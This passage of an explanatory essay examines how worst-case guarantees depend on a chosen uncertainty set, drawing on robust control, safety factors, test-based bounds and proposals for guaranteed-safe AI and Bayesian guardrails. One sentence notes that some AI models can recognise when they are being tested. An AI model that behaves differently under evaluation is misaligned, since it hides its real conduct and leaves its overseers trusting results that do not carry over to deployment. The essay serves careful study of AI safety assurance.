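# Who Chooses the Worst Case, and How Conservative AI Safety Margins Should Be

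## What does a worst-case guarantee promise?

A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a system will meet a requirement under every condition in a stated collection, including the least favourable one. Structural engineers make such claims about bridges, control engineers about autopilots, and programmers about compression and encryption software. Some AI researchers want them for AI systems. Unlike a test result, a worst-case guarantee covers untested conditions in the collection, and unlike an average, it doesn't let good cases make up for bad ones. Its main weakness is that a person has to decide which conditions the collection includes.

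If a shelf is correctly labelled "maximum load 50 kg", it will hold every load up to 50 kg, but someone with 60 kg of books can't tell from the label whether it will hold them. It may, since makers usually leave some margin, or it may come off the wall, and the label is accurate in both cases. The guarantee also depends on conditions other than weight. The maker probably assumed a still load, spread along the board, with the brackets screwed into brick. If so, the guarantee doesn't cover a 15 kg toddler climbing on a shelf fixed to plasterboard.

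### What "every" ranges over

The general form is short:

*For every d in D, the requirement holds.*

Here d stands for one condition that the system might meet, such as a load, an error in the model or an attack. D, the uncertainty set, contains all the conditions against which the design has to work. A robust guarantee is a proof or argument that the sentence is true for a stated D. Robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best design with such a guarantee, uses the same form. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes the set as "user specified". The mathematics helps a designer handle the conditions in D once D has been chosen, but deciding what D should include is mostly up to the user.

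Gorissen and colleagues list among the theory's basic assumptions that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences if and only if the actual data fall inside the set. This is harmless as a mathematical convention, but it would be a generous rule for assigning blame, because decision makers could reduce their responsibility by choosing a smaller set.

When D contains infinitely many conditions, the usual approach is to find the worst one and check that. This is easy for weight on a shelf, because a shelf that holds 50 kg will also hold 20 kg. In harder cases, a designer can solve the problem for a few scenarios, search D for a scenario that breaks the solution, add it and solve again. Both methods search only within D, so "worst case" means the worst case in the set that somebody chose. Raising the set's upper limit from 50 kg to 60 kg changes the worst case.

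Drawing the set takes three choices, which control engineers display more openly than most. In their notation a "plant" is the system under control, and Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, write the set of possible plants as

P = P₀ + WΔ, with |Δ| ≤ 1 at every frequency.

P₀ is the nominal model, the best guess at how the system behaves. Δ is the deviation from that model. Letting Δ be any stable response of limited size is a choice about which kind of error to consider. W sets how large the error may be, and it can vary with frequency because models of physical systems tend to be accurate for slow movements and poor for fast ones. For the shelf, the nominal model is a rigid board on a brick wall, the permitted deviation is in the weight, and its size limit is 50 kg.

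Any of the three can be wrong. Dahleh and colleagues design a controller for a beam that a motor swings from one end. On the nominal model, which treats the beam as rigid, the controller looks excellent. In practice it performs poorly, because it acts fast enough to set off the beam's bending, and the model contains no bending. They then keep the rigid model and widen the set until it includes a beam that bends. A second controller meets the stability condition for the whole of the wider set, and it responds about a thousand times more slowly. (It was a first try, not the fastest controller that the set allows.)

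### Conditions inside the set and outside it

The conditions that can really occur also form a set, though nobody has a complete list of them. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, compare this set with the one the designer modelled and get three groups. Some conditions are both modelled and possible, such as 30 kg of books lying still, and the guarantee applies to these. Others are modelled but never happen. If nobody in the house owns more than 30 kg of books, the steel that carries the last 20 kg is wasted. This is conservatism, which means giving up performance or benefit to guard against conditions that are rare or never occur. The remaining conditions, such as the toddler, can happen but are not in the model, so the maker's calculations leave out the risk they carry.

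A design can be too conservative in one respect and not conservative enough in another, which is easy to forget when people argue over which it is. The shelf, for example, can have more steel than its owner will ever need and still come out of the plasterboard.

Enlarging D helps only up to a point. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of linear control systems, any controller that keeps the system stable over a finite range of parameter values will fail to do so at some value outside that range. The theorem does not show that such a value will ever occur, but in some systems it can. In a draining tank, for example, one coefficient of the standard linear model grows without limit as the liquid level falls towards zero, so a design that assumes any upper bound on that coefficient leaves out some liquid levels.

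The name for how well D matches reality is coverage: the probability that the conditions actually met lie inside the set. It enters the risk of a worst-case design, which Chen and colleagues write as a product:

risk = P(condition outside D) × P(failure, given a condition outside D).

The first term is one minus the coverage. If coverage is 98% and the shelf falls in half of the conditions outside D, the risk is 1%, even with a flawless proof. Chen and colleagues argue that a design that accepts a small risk inside D can be safer overall.

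Coverage can also make a design look worse than it is because, as Gorissen and colleagues point out, a requirement often holds for many conditions outside the set. In their extreme case, D contains only the nominal value. Its coverage is zero, but a constraint that is only just satisfied at the nominal value still holds half the time if errors are equally likely to fall on either side. A system with low coverage may therefore be safe, but the guarantee isn't what makes it so.

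### The proof and its premise

A worst-case argument combines a proof that the requirement holds throughout D with a premise that reality stays inside D. Other people can check the proof, but doing so gives them no evidence that the premise is true.

Software gives the clearest example, because a computer can check every step of a proof about a program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for every input smaller than 1 gigabyte. That size limit is the edge of D, and it is unrelated to how people use zlib. De Moura explains that the AI chose it because it was enough to finish the proof.

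Two months later a programmer set another AI agent to attack the new program, and described the result in a blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Over about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere, one in the unverified code that reads archive files and the other in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on to run. Neither bug contradicts the theorem. This is a good result for formal proof, but it also shows that bugs can remain in code the proof doesn't cover.

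*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal proof as a way to oversee AI, proposes that a machine check the long mechanical part of an argument while a person reads the short statement at the end and decides whether it answers the right question. The person's part is hard, even if it is short. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents in the physical world, warns that writing a correct specification (the formal statement of what a system must do) is error-prone. De Moura writes that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor encodes values as well as logic, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means, which is partly a political choice.

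Doubt about a premise can swamp the number that a careful analysis produces. Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, stress. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the flaw is there. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Both one-in-a-thousand figures are guesses, but not wild ones. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals do.

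The same authors consider an argument sound if its theory is adequate, its model is adequate, and its calculation is correct. A machine-checked proof can bring doubt about the calculation close to zero, but it doesn't reduce doubt about the theory or the model.

The best-known proposal for worst-case guarantees in AI openly accepts this dependence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system come with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that any safety strategy rests on beliefs that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason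 to write assumptions down, though it isn't evidence that they are true.

Small errors in the model can quickly weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

### Margins, factors, probabilities and opponents

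People seldom write D out as a set. More often they give a distance, a multiplier, a probability or a description of an opponent.

A safety margin is the distance between the expected condition and the point at which the system fails or a risk becomes unacceptable, such as the minimum separation between aircraft. A safety factor is the number by which the design load is multiplied to get the required strength. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes margins as additive and factors as multiplicative, a difference that matters when the scale changes. If the 50 kg shelf fails at 75 kg, it has a margin of 25 kg and a factor of 1.5. A 200 kg shelf would fail at 225 kg with the same margin and at 300 kg with the same factor.

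Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of the failure, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Loads and materials fit into D as larger deviations from the nominal model, but an imperfect theory, an unknown mechanism or a designer's mistake is a fault in the model itself. So a safety factor partly specifies D and partly serves as a reserve against whatever D leaves out. That reserve helps only with problems that extra strength can solve.

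A limit on the probability of failure describes D indirectly, by how much the design may leave uncovered. Structural engineers often restate this limit as a reliability index, the distance from failure in standard deviations. The uncertain quantities in a design will rarely all take their worst values together, so a designer who accepts a small chance of failure can drop the extreme combinations from the set and make the design cheaper. How a designer trims the set matters as well as how much. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), robustness depends mainly on the set's shape and size, and greater reliability costs more.

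But the calculation needs a probability distribution, and failures happen in its tails, where data are thin. Hansson notes that engineers often cannot tell from measurements of a material's strength which of two standard distributions fits, when the two agree in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need probabilistic analysis to set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, and safety factors for dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability. Building rules already combine the two. In the method described in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007), the designer typically starts from a load that only 5% of loads exceed and a strength that only 5% of specimens fall below, and then applies a safety factor to each.

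A threat model specifies who might cause harm, and with what knowledge, access and resources. D then consists of opponents and everything they could do. Unlike books on a shelf, an attacker looks for the weak bracket, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Testing has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues say of AI systems that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

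Anyone who writes a threat model must also answer a question that Hansson puts to all designers, "safe against what?" People hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but traditionally not if someone throws objects from it onto the vehicles below, and they did not set that boundary by calculation.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The standard definition it quotes confines the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", a phrase that serves the same purpose as D. Even a safety case with no formulas rests on assumptions about who will use the system, for what, and how closely the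 tests resemble that use, and its conclusion is supported only where those assumptions hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. Its failure rate in the same kind of driving is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, and then the failure rate could be anything, despite the earlier record.

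## Can data confirm the assumed uncertainty set?

Measurements can show that an uncertainty set is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough. One observed condition outside the set is enough to contradict it, but the next condition could fall outside no matter how many earlier ones fell inside. A designer can get only weaker assurance, such as a set that no data has contradicted so far or a statistical bound that holds as long as future conditions resemble past ones.

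### Testing a set against a record

Control engineers call the basic test "model validation", which is a slightly unfortunate name. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, start from a nominal model and a set that allows two kinds of departure from it. The noise, w, stands for unknown signals that enter from outside, and the perturbation, Δ, stands for errors in the model itself. After scaling, neither may be larger than 1. The engineer feeds a known input u into the real system, records the output y, and asks:

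*Is there a w and a Δ, each no larger than 1, with which the model turns u into exactly y?*

The assumed uncertainty set is wrong if none of its members could have produced the system's observed behavior. If at least one could have, the set survives, but the real system may still lie outside it, and an experiment that nobody has run yet could contradict the set. As Smith and Doyle put it, "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) apply the same test to signals recorded over time, whereas Smith and Doyle work frequency by frequency.

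To apply the test to a shelf, suppose the nominal model predicts 0.1 mm of sag per kilogram. The set allows up to 0.5 mm of further sag for whatever the model leaves out, and the gauge is accurate to within 0.2 mm. Under 20 kg of books, the model predicts 2 mm of sag, so the highest reading the set and gauge error can explain is 2.7 mm. A reading of 2.6 mm is therefore consistent with the set, while a reading of 2.8 mm would show that the set is too small.

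Even then, the data doesn't settle which part of the set to enlarge. The shelf may be softer than the maker thought, or the gauge may be less accurate. Smith and Doyle call the problem "poorly posed", because an engineer can attribute the whole mismatch between model and data to either noise or model error, and they know of no systematic theory for choosing the bounds. In practice, engineers run many experiments to separate the two. The choice matters because, in a linear model, model error can make a stable system unstable but added noise can't, so an engineer who attributes every mismatch to noise will end up with a set that contains no unstable systems.

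### A floor and a loose ceiling

Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, turn the yes-or-no test into two measurements of size. The optimistic version finds the smallest set that can explain the data, and the pessimistic version finds the smallest set that contains every disturbance the data allows. If a gauge accurate to 0.2 mm reads 2.6 mm on the shelf, the extra sag was between 0.4 and 0.8 mm, so the optimistic limit is 0.4 mm and the pessimistic limit is 0.8 mm.

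The optimistic limit is a firm lower bound, since any smaller set of the same shape is inconsistent with the data. It can only rise as data comes in, because the set must also account for each new measurement. The pessimistic limit is a much looser upper bound, and it may not exist. It requires enough measurements to constrain the disturbances and a bound on the measurement noise. If the gauge could be wrong by any amount, the extra sag could have been any size. The pessimistic limit therefore depends on a second uncertainty set, for the gauge's error, which someone also had to choose.

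Hühnerbein and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated pendulum mounted on a cart. They described it with a linear model, so the "disturbance" was the error from treating a curved relationship as a straight one. As they added data, the floor rose steadily, while the ceiling stayed above it but moved both up and down. Because the ceiling can rise with the next batch of data, it covers only the disturbances that may have occurred during the recording, not everything the system could do later.

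### Why a good fit proves little

The best-known statement of the problem outside control engineering is in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, by Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994). They wrote about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which officials wanted to use to judge whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. They argue that people can verify a claim only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is known to be correct. A model of a natural system is open because its inputs are incomplete, it averages over fine detail, and the measurements used to check it rest on their own assumptions.

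Oreskes and colleagues argue that a match between prediction and observation doesn't prove that the model is true. If someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. More than one model can fit the same data, and two mistakes in one model can cancel out without anyone being able to tell. They expected the same to hold for many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

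By this standard nobody has ever verified a scientific theory, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that. They say that evidence can still confirm a model by degrees, and that more numerous and more varied observations make it more probable. Their argument therefore leaves open how much confidence a good fit deserves, which depends on the track records of such models. They cite a review of five studies that compared old groundwater forecasts with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had the wrong picture of the system or failed to foresee a change in it, and several had fitted their models to records too short to show the natural range of conditions. Five studies is a small sample, but a good fit to past data won't reveal these kinds of errors.

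*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) gives a geometric reason why data may not confirm the assumed uncertainty set. If a system's output depends linearly on two inputs, its possible behaviour lies on a flat plane, and a few measurements fix the plane everywhere. Nonlinear behaviour lies on a curved surface, so measurements in one region don't show its shape elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a fighter aircraft's wing with a missile bolted to it. The wing's resonance frequency changes with how hard engineers shake it, because of friction and small gaps in the bolted joint. A team that only shook the wing gently could fit a model closely to all its data and still have the wrong resonance frequency for rough flight.

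Schoukens and Ljung reasonably allow extrapolation where physical insight gives the shape of the surface, but then the physics supports the claim about untested conditions, and the data supports it only indirectly. They call validation a "rather subjective and pragmatic problem", but non-specialists tend to read the term as a stronger claim. *Ground-water models* (1993) warns that the word "validated" gives a model an aura of correctness that many modellers wouldn't claim for it.

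### What a clean test record supports

If a system has the same probability p of failing each test, independently of the others, a run of passes can be used to put an upper bound on p. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

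After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million such tests. The bound is the highest failure rate the tests can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. People who monitor drug safety use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of them look more common than they are.

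Higher confidence requires relatively few extra tests. Moving from 95% to 99.9999% confidence multiplies the number of tests by less than five, whereas demonstrating a failure rate ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

The rule also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the system. If a team tries 1,000 variants on the same tests and keeps one that passes, that variant may have passed by luck. According to a formula in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013), the team then needs about 33,000 tests instead of 10,000 to support the same claim of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That is a fairly small increase for trying 1,000 variants, but a team that doesn't account for it will overstate its evidence.

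Control engineers often go further and use random samples to produce the design itself. In the scenario approach, which Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, the designer draws N conditions at random from the uncertainty set and finds the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. The designer ignores the rest of the set. This works because, for convex problems (roughly, those where a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), a design that satisfies enough random conditions will satisfy nearly all the others. Enough means

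N ≥ (2/e)(ln(1/b) + d).

Here e is the highest probability of failure the designer will accept, b is the accepted chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to a design that fails more often than that, and d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust. For e = 0.01, b = one in a million and d = 10, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,764 samples. Alamo and colleagues tightened the formula, which reduces the number to about 3,610. Under the original formula, lowering e to one in a million while keeping b and d the same raises the number to about 48 million.

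Under the scenario approach, the design meets the requirement in at least 99% of conditions, measured by probability, rather than in every condition, and the designer knows nothing about which conditions make up the rest. This is a good trade-off for a control system that occasionally performs a little worse than planned, but a bad one if the remaining conditions include a catastrophe.

### The assumption behind both bounds

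The 3/n rule and the scenario bound both require the tests to be independent draws from the distribution of conditions the system will meet in use. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, describe the modern theory as "distribution-free". This means that nobody has to know the distribution, but the observations must still come independently from a single one, and the bound covers new conditions only if they come from it too.

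Sometimes the designer chooses the probability distribution instead of estimating it from data. In one example, Campi and colleagues design a controller for a system whose behaviour depends on two uncertain parameters. They choose to treat every value in the permitted range as equally likely, draw 5,206 pairs of values, and obtain a guarantee that covers all but 1% of cases. They explain that the probabilities in such a problem may describe how often conditions occur, or only how much importance the designer gives them. In the second case, the 1% is measured by the designer's weighting, and the conditions it covers could occur during any share of the system's working life.

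A small mismatch between testing and deployment can greatly raise the possible failure rate. Suppose the tests never sample a fraction q of deployment conditions but represent the rest perfectly. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate in deployment could still be as high as about 3/n + q. If q is one in a thousand, this upper bound is about one in a thousand after 3 million clean tests, and 3 billion would hardly lower it.

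In some settings, we have good reason to expect a mismatch between test data and real use. Other drivers may adapt to self-driving cars, attackers can target whatever the stated uncertainty set leaves out, and some AI models can recognise that they are being tested. Testers can reduce the problem by sampling from real use, but those samples only cover past use.

### Sets that come from the data

Distributionally robust optimization is an attempt to relax the assumption that the recorded data exactly represent the future. The uncertainty set becomes all probability distributions within some radius r of the distribution in the data, and the designer looks for the design with the best worst-case performance across that set. The usual measure of distance is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into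 the other when moved as efficiently as possible.

The guarantee then depends on the radius r. According to *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the argument works if the set contains the true distribution with some stated probability, such as 95%. The worst-case cost is then an upper bound on the true average cost, with the same confidence. Theorists have derived formulas for such an r, which shrinks as data accumulates. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) quotes a rate proportional to n raised to the power −1/max(2, d), where d is now the number of uncertain quantities. At this rate, halving the radius takes four times as much data with one or two uncertain quantities and 1,024 times as much with ten.

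These formulas have assumptions of their own, usually about extremes. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) assumes that the true distribution is "light-tailed", meaning very large values are very rare. Its condition is strict enough to exclude the ordinary bell curve. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, describes another formula that requires the width of the range containing every possible value. To use it, the designer has to specify in advance how extreme conditions can get, which the data was supposed to establish.

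Many designers choose the radius without the formulas. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use cross-validation, in which they try various radii on part of the data and see which does well on the rest. This is sensible engineering, but a radius chosen to suit the available data doesn't come with a known confidence that the set contains the true distribution. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a convenient radius from conformal prediction, a method for drawing a range that will contain a chosen share of new observations, but notes that this radius generally doesn't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution either.

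A radius that shrinks towards zero is also unsuited to guarding against change. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* describes it as a defence against overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of one sample for real patterns, and which more data does cure. To guard against a shift, r has to be at least as large as the shift, and data from before the shift doesn't show how large it will be.

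### Sets that come from beliefs

A different approach starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates these as evidence arrives. The uncertainty set consists of the hypotheses that are still plausible. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It ranks hypotheses by their updated (posterior) probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold some large share β of the total. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case expected result across the hypotheses it has kept. Because such a pessimistic agent would rarely try anything, it can defer to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, given an assumption about the list of hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an unprecedented kind of event.

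In their 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied a related idea to AI guardrails. Before an AI system acts, a separate program would estimate the probability of harm under a cautious but still plausible hypothesis, and block the action if that probability were too high.

The attraction is that nobody has to state a limit in kilograms or millimetres, and the set narrows by itself as evidence comes in. But it protects people only if it contains the truth, and that depends on β in an awkward way. The true hypothesis drops out only when the others hold at least β between them, which leaves it with a posterior probability of 1 − β or less. A standard inequality says that the chance of the true hypothesis ever falling to a fraction δ of its prior probability is at most δ. Therefore, to keep the truth in the set for good with probability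 at least 1 − δ, it's enough to choose

β > 1 − δ × (prior probability of the truth).

If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a thousand and the designer wants 99% confidence, β has to exceed 0.99999. If the prior is one in a billion, β needs eleven nines after the decimal point. The designer can't tell which figure is right without knowing which hypothesis is true. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, its prior is zero and no β below 1 is enough. More evidence may then make matters worse by concentrating belief on the listed hypothesis that fits least badly.

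Nobody can verify the confidence level and the assumption about tails in distributionally robust optimization, or the prior and the list of hypotheses in the Bayesian proposals. Moving the unverifiable choice there can still be worthwhile, since an engineer may find it easier to defend a list of hypotheses than a bare number. But it would be a mistake to call the resulting set "data-driven" without also stating these choices.

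### What data can do

Data can easily show that an uncertainty set is too small. In Dahleh and colleagues' example of a beam swung by a motor, one recording of the beam bending would have ruled out the rigid model as a full description. The test also works once a system is in use. Smith and Doyle suggest running it continuously and tracking how much noise and perturbation the model needs to explain each new stretch of data. A gradual increase may mean the system is wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean something has broken. This monitoring can't prevent the first departure from the set, so it is most useful where problems develop slowly enough for someone to respond.

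Data can also bound ordinary variation, which occurs often enough for testers to sample. A yes-or-no verdict discards information here. Halder and Bhattacharya (2014) instead compare the full distribution of a model's outputs with that of the measurements, and estimate the probability that the two agree to within a tolerance. The user sets the tolerance and can vary it over time, for example to hold an aircraft model to a stricter standard during take-off and landing.

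How much a test adds depends on where the model could have failed. Oreskes and colleagues discuss nuclear-waste modellers who thought it wasteful to test a model in conditions that didn't matter for meeting the regulations. Oreskes and colleagues concede that this is sometimes right, but argue that success in unfamiliar conditions is important support for a model, and that failure there helps to show where it stops working. If the shelf has already held 30 kg of books for a year, its owner will learn very little from leaving them there another month. The owner would learn more by putting the same load on a spare shelf fixed to plasterboard.

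## How do control engineers choose an uncertainty set?

Control engineers usually start from a nominal model, estimate how wrong it could be for slow and for fast movements, and require the controller to work despite any error up to that size. They base the estimates on tests, part tolerances and experience. Aircraft designers also work to standard margins in official specifications, though on some aircraft they can't meet them.

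A feedback controller, such as a car's cruise control, measures what a system is doing, compares that with what the system should be doing, and acts on the difference. With a perfect model of the car, the road and the wind, an engineer could calculate every throttle setting in advance and leave out the speedometer. *Loop Shaping*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, quotes the control theorist Isaac Horowitz, who was amazed at how many people didn't know that uncertainty is the main reason for feedback. But each correction also changes the next measurement, so a correction that is too strong or too late can add to the error.

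### A loop with an unknown delay

Suppose a motor moves a camera along a rail towards a mark, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

speed = k × distance.

With k = 10 per second, a camera 1 cm from the mark moves at 10 cm per second and slows down as it gets closer. Control engineers write this loop as k/s, where 1/s represents adding up speed over time to get position. If the controller always receives the current distance without delay, the loop is stable for every positive k.

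Now suppose each measurement arrives T seconds late. The camera keeps moving for a moment after it has reached the mark, overshoots, and then turns back too late as well. With x for the distance,

rate of change of x at time t = −k × (x at time t − T).

At the limit of stability, the loop's swings neither grow nor die away. A sine wave satisfies the equation if its frequency is k radians per second and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, which means kT = π/2. The swings die away if the delay is shorter and grow if it is longer, so the loop is stable if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57.

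At k = 10, the loop stays stable for any delay below 0.157 seconds. Halving k to 5 doubles the limit to 0.314 seconds, but the camera then takes about twice as long to reach the mark. If the delay never exceeds 0.15 seconds, the lower k is unnecessarily conservative.

Suppose an engineer assumes the delay is at most 0.15 seconds, chooses k = 10 and proves the loop is stable. If the true delay is 0.2 seconds, then kT is 2 and the loop is unstable, though the slower controller would have been stable. The swings nearly double with every cycle of about three quarters of a second, so an error of 1 mm would grow to 1 m in about eight seconds on a long enough rail. The proof is still valid, because it covers only delays up to 0.15 seconds.

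### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Some controllers tolerate only much smaller errors than this one. From the late 1950s, engineers began using computers to find "optimal" controllers, and the standard method became linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. The designer writes down a linear model, treats disturbances and measurement noise as random, with bell-curve distributions, and assigns penalties to errors and control effort. The mathematics then gives the controller with the lowest average penalty. One part of the controller estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and the other acts on that estimate. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, attribute LQG's popularity partly to its working for systems with many inputs and outputs, and note that designers used it for spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models were often available.

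When sensors measure the whole state directly, the second part has generous guaranteed margins. The loop stays stable even if the strength of that part's response falls by half or rises without limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose whole abstract reads "There are none," used a counterexample to show that no such guarantee holds once the controller has to estimate the state.

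His example has two states, one input and one measurement. He supposed that the real input is m times as strong as the model predicts, and showed that the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

Here d depends on how much random disturbance the designer assumes, and f depends on the weight given to errors relative to control effort. Both are always greater than 4, so an input 6.25% stronger than the model predicts makes the loop unstable whatever values the designer chooses. If the disturbance and the weight are both set to 1,000, an excess of less than 0.1% is enough, and few engineers know the strength of a motor that precisely.

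This doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile, but Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each one, as users of older methods always had to. He also pointed out that assuming more disturbance made this design worse, although many engineers regarded that as a way to make a design less sensitive.

LQG allows for uncertainty about the disturbances but treats the model as exact, and assuming more noise is no substitute for accounting for errors in the model. During the 1980s, Doyle, George Zames and others developed robust control, which includes these errors in the design problem from the start.

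### Drawing the set frequency by frequency

The usual set in robust control is

P = P₀(1 + WΔ), with |Δ| ≤ 1 at every frequency.

As in the beam example, P₀ is the nominal model and Δ is any stable error of limited size, but W is now a fraction of the model's own response. If W is 0.1 at some frequency, the real response there is within 10% of the prediction. Once W exceeds 1, the engineer can't use the model to predict even which way the system will move.

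Let H be the closed-loop response, meaning the share of a commanded movement that the controlled system follows at each frequency. The loop is stable for every member of the set if

|W × H| < 1 at every frequency.

A model error produces a deviation, which feedback sends around the loop again. Each pass multiplies the deviation by at most |W × H|, so it dies out if this product is below 1 at every frequency. Engineers call this the small-gain condition. It is exact for this set, because if the product reaches 1 at any frequency, at least one permitted error makes the loop unstable. In practice, the controller can only follow commands that are slow enough for the model to be reliable.

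The camera example shows how the shape of the set can make a design more conservative. The engineer uses the loop without delay as the nominal model and treats the delay as the error. A delay of T changes the response at frequency ω by a fraction 2 sin(ωT/2), up to a maximum of 2. If W follows that curve exactly, the small-gain condition allows a delay of 0.148 seconds at k = 10. This is below the true limit of 0.157 seconds because the set also contains errors of the same size that no delay could produce. If W is instead the straight line ωT, which is simpler and lies slightly above the curve, the engineer can guarantee only 0.1 seconds. Guaranteeing 0.157 seconds would then require slowing the controller from k = 10 to about 6.4.

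Where test data exist, the engineer can measure the response of several copies of the system under various loads, plot their fractional differences from the model, and draw W above the highest points. The engineer has to judge how far above because, as Halder and Bhattacharya note, no finite number of measurements can validate a model.

Engineers base the set partly on tolerances. Boeing's *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (1975), written to explain a US military specification for flight controls, lists errors in the model, manufacturing differences, wear, ageing, abnormal power supplies, and mistakes in calibration and maintenance. It also warns that most aircraft undergo a series of minor changes after they enter service, and that these can add up to a significant change in stability. Engineers can't measure these changes when they choose the set, because other people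 will make them years later.

Engineers rely most on judgement at high frequencies. Stein (2003), in a lecture he first gave in 1989, defines "available bandwidth" as the frequency up to which the real system stays close to the model. For the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, he estimated limits of about 120 radians per second for the sensors, 100 for the airflow, 70 for the actuators that move the control surfaces, and 40 for both the computers and the bending of the airframe. He took the lowest, 40, as the available bandwidth.

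Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this against NASA's detailed models. He agrees that the available bandwidth was 40, but not with Stein's reasons. The airframe's first bending frequency was nearer 70, and the computers were fast enough. According to Grauer, the limit came from the actuators, and the control law raised it from about 25 to 40. If he is right, the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein assumed it was a fixed property of the hardware.

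### Giving the set a structure

A machine often has several uncertain parts. The simplest uncertainty set combines all their errors into one Δ of limited size, but this also allows errors that could occur only if the machine had a connection it doesn't have.

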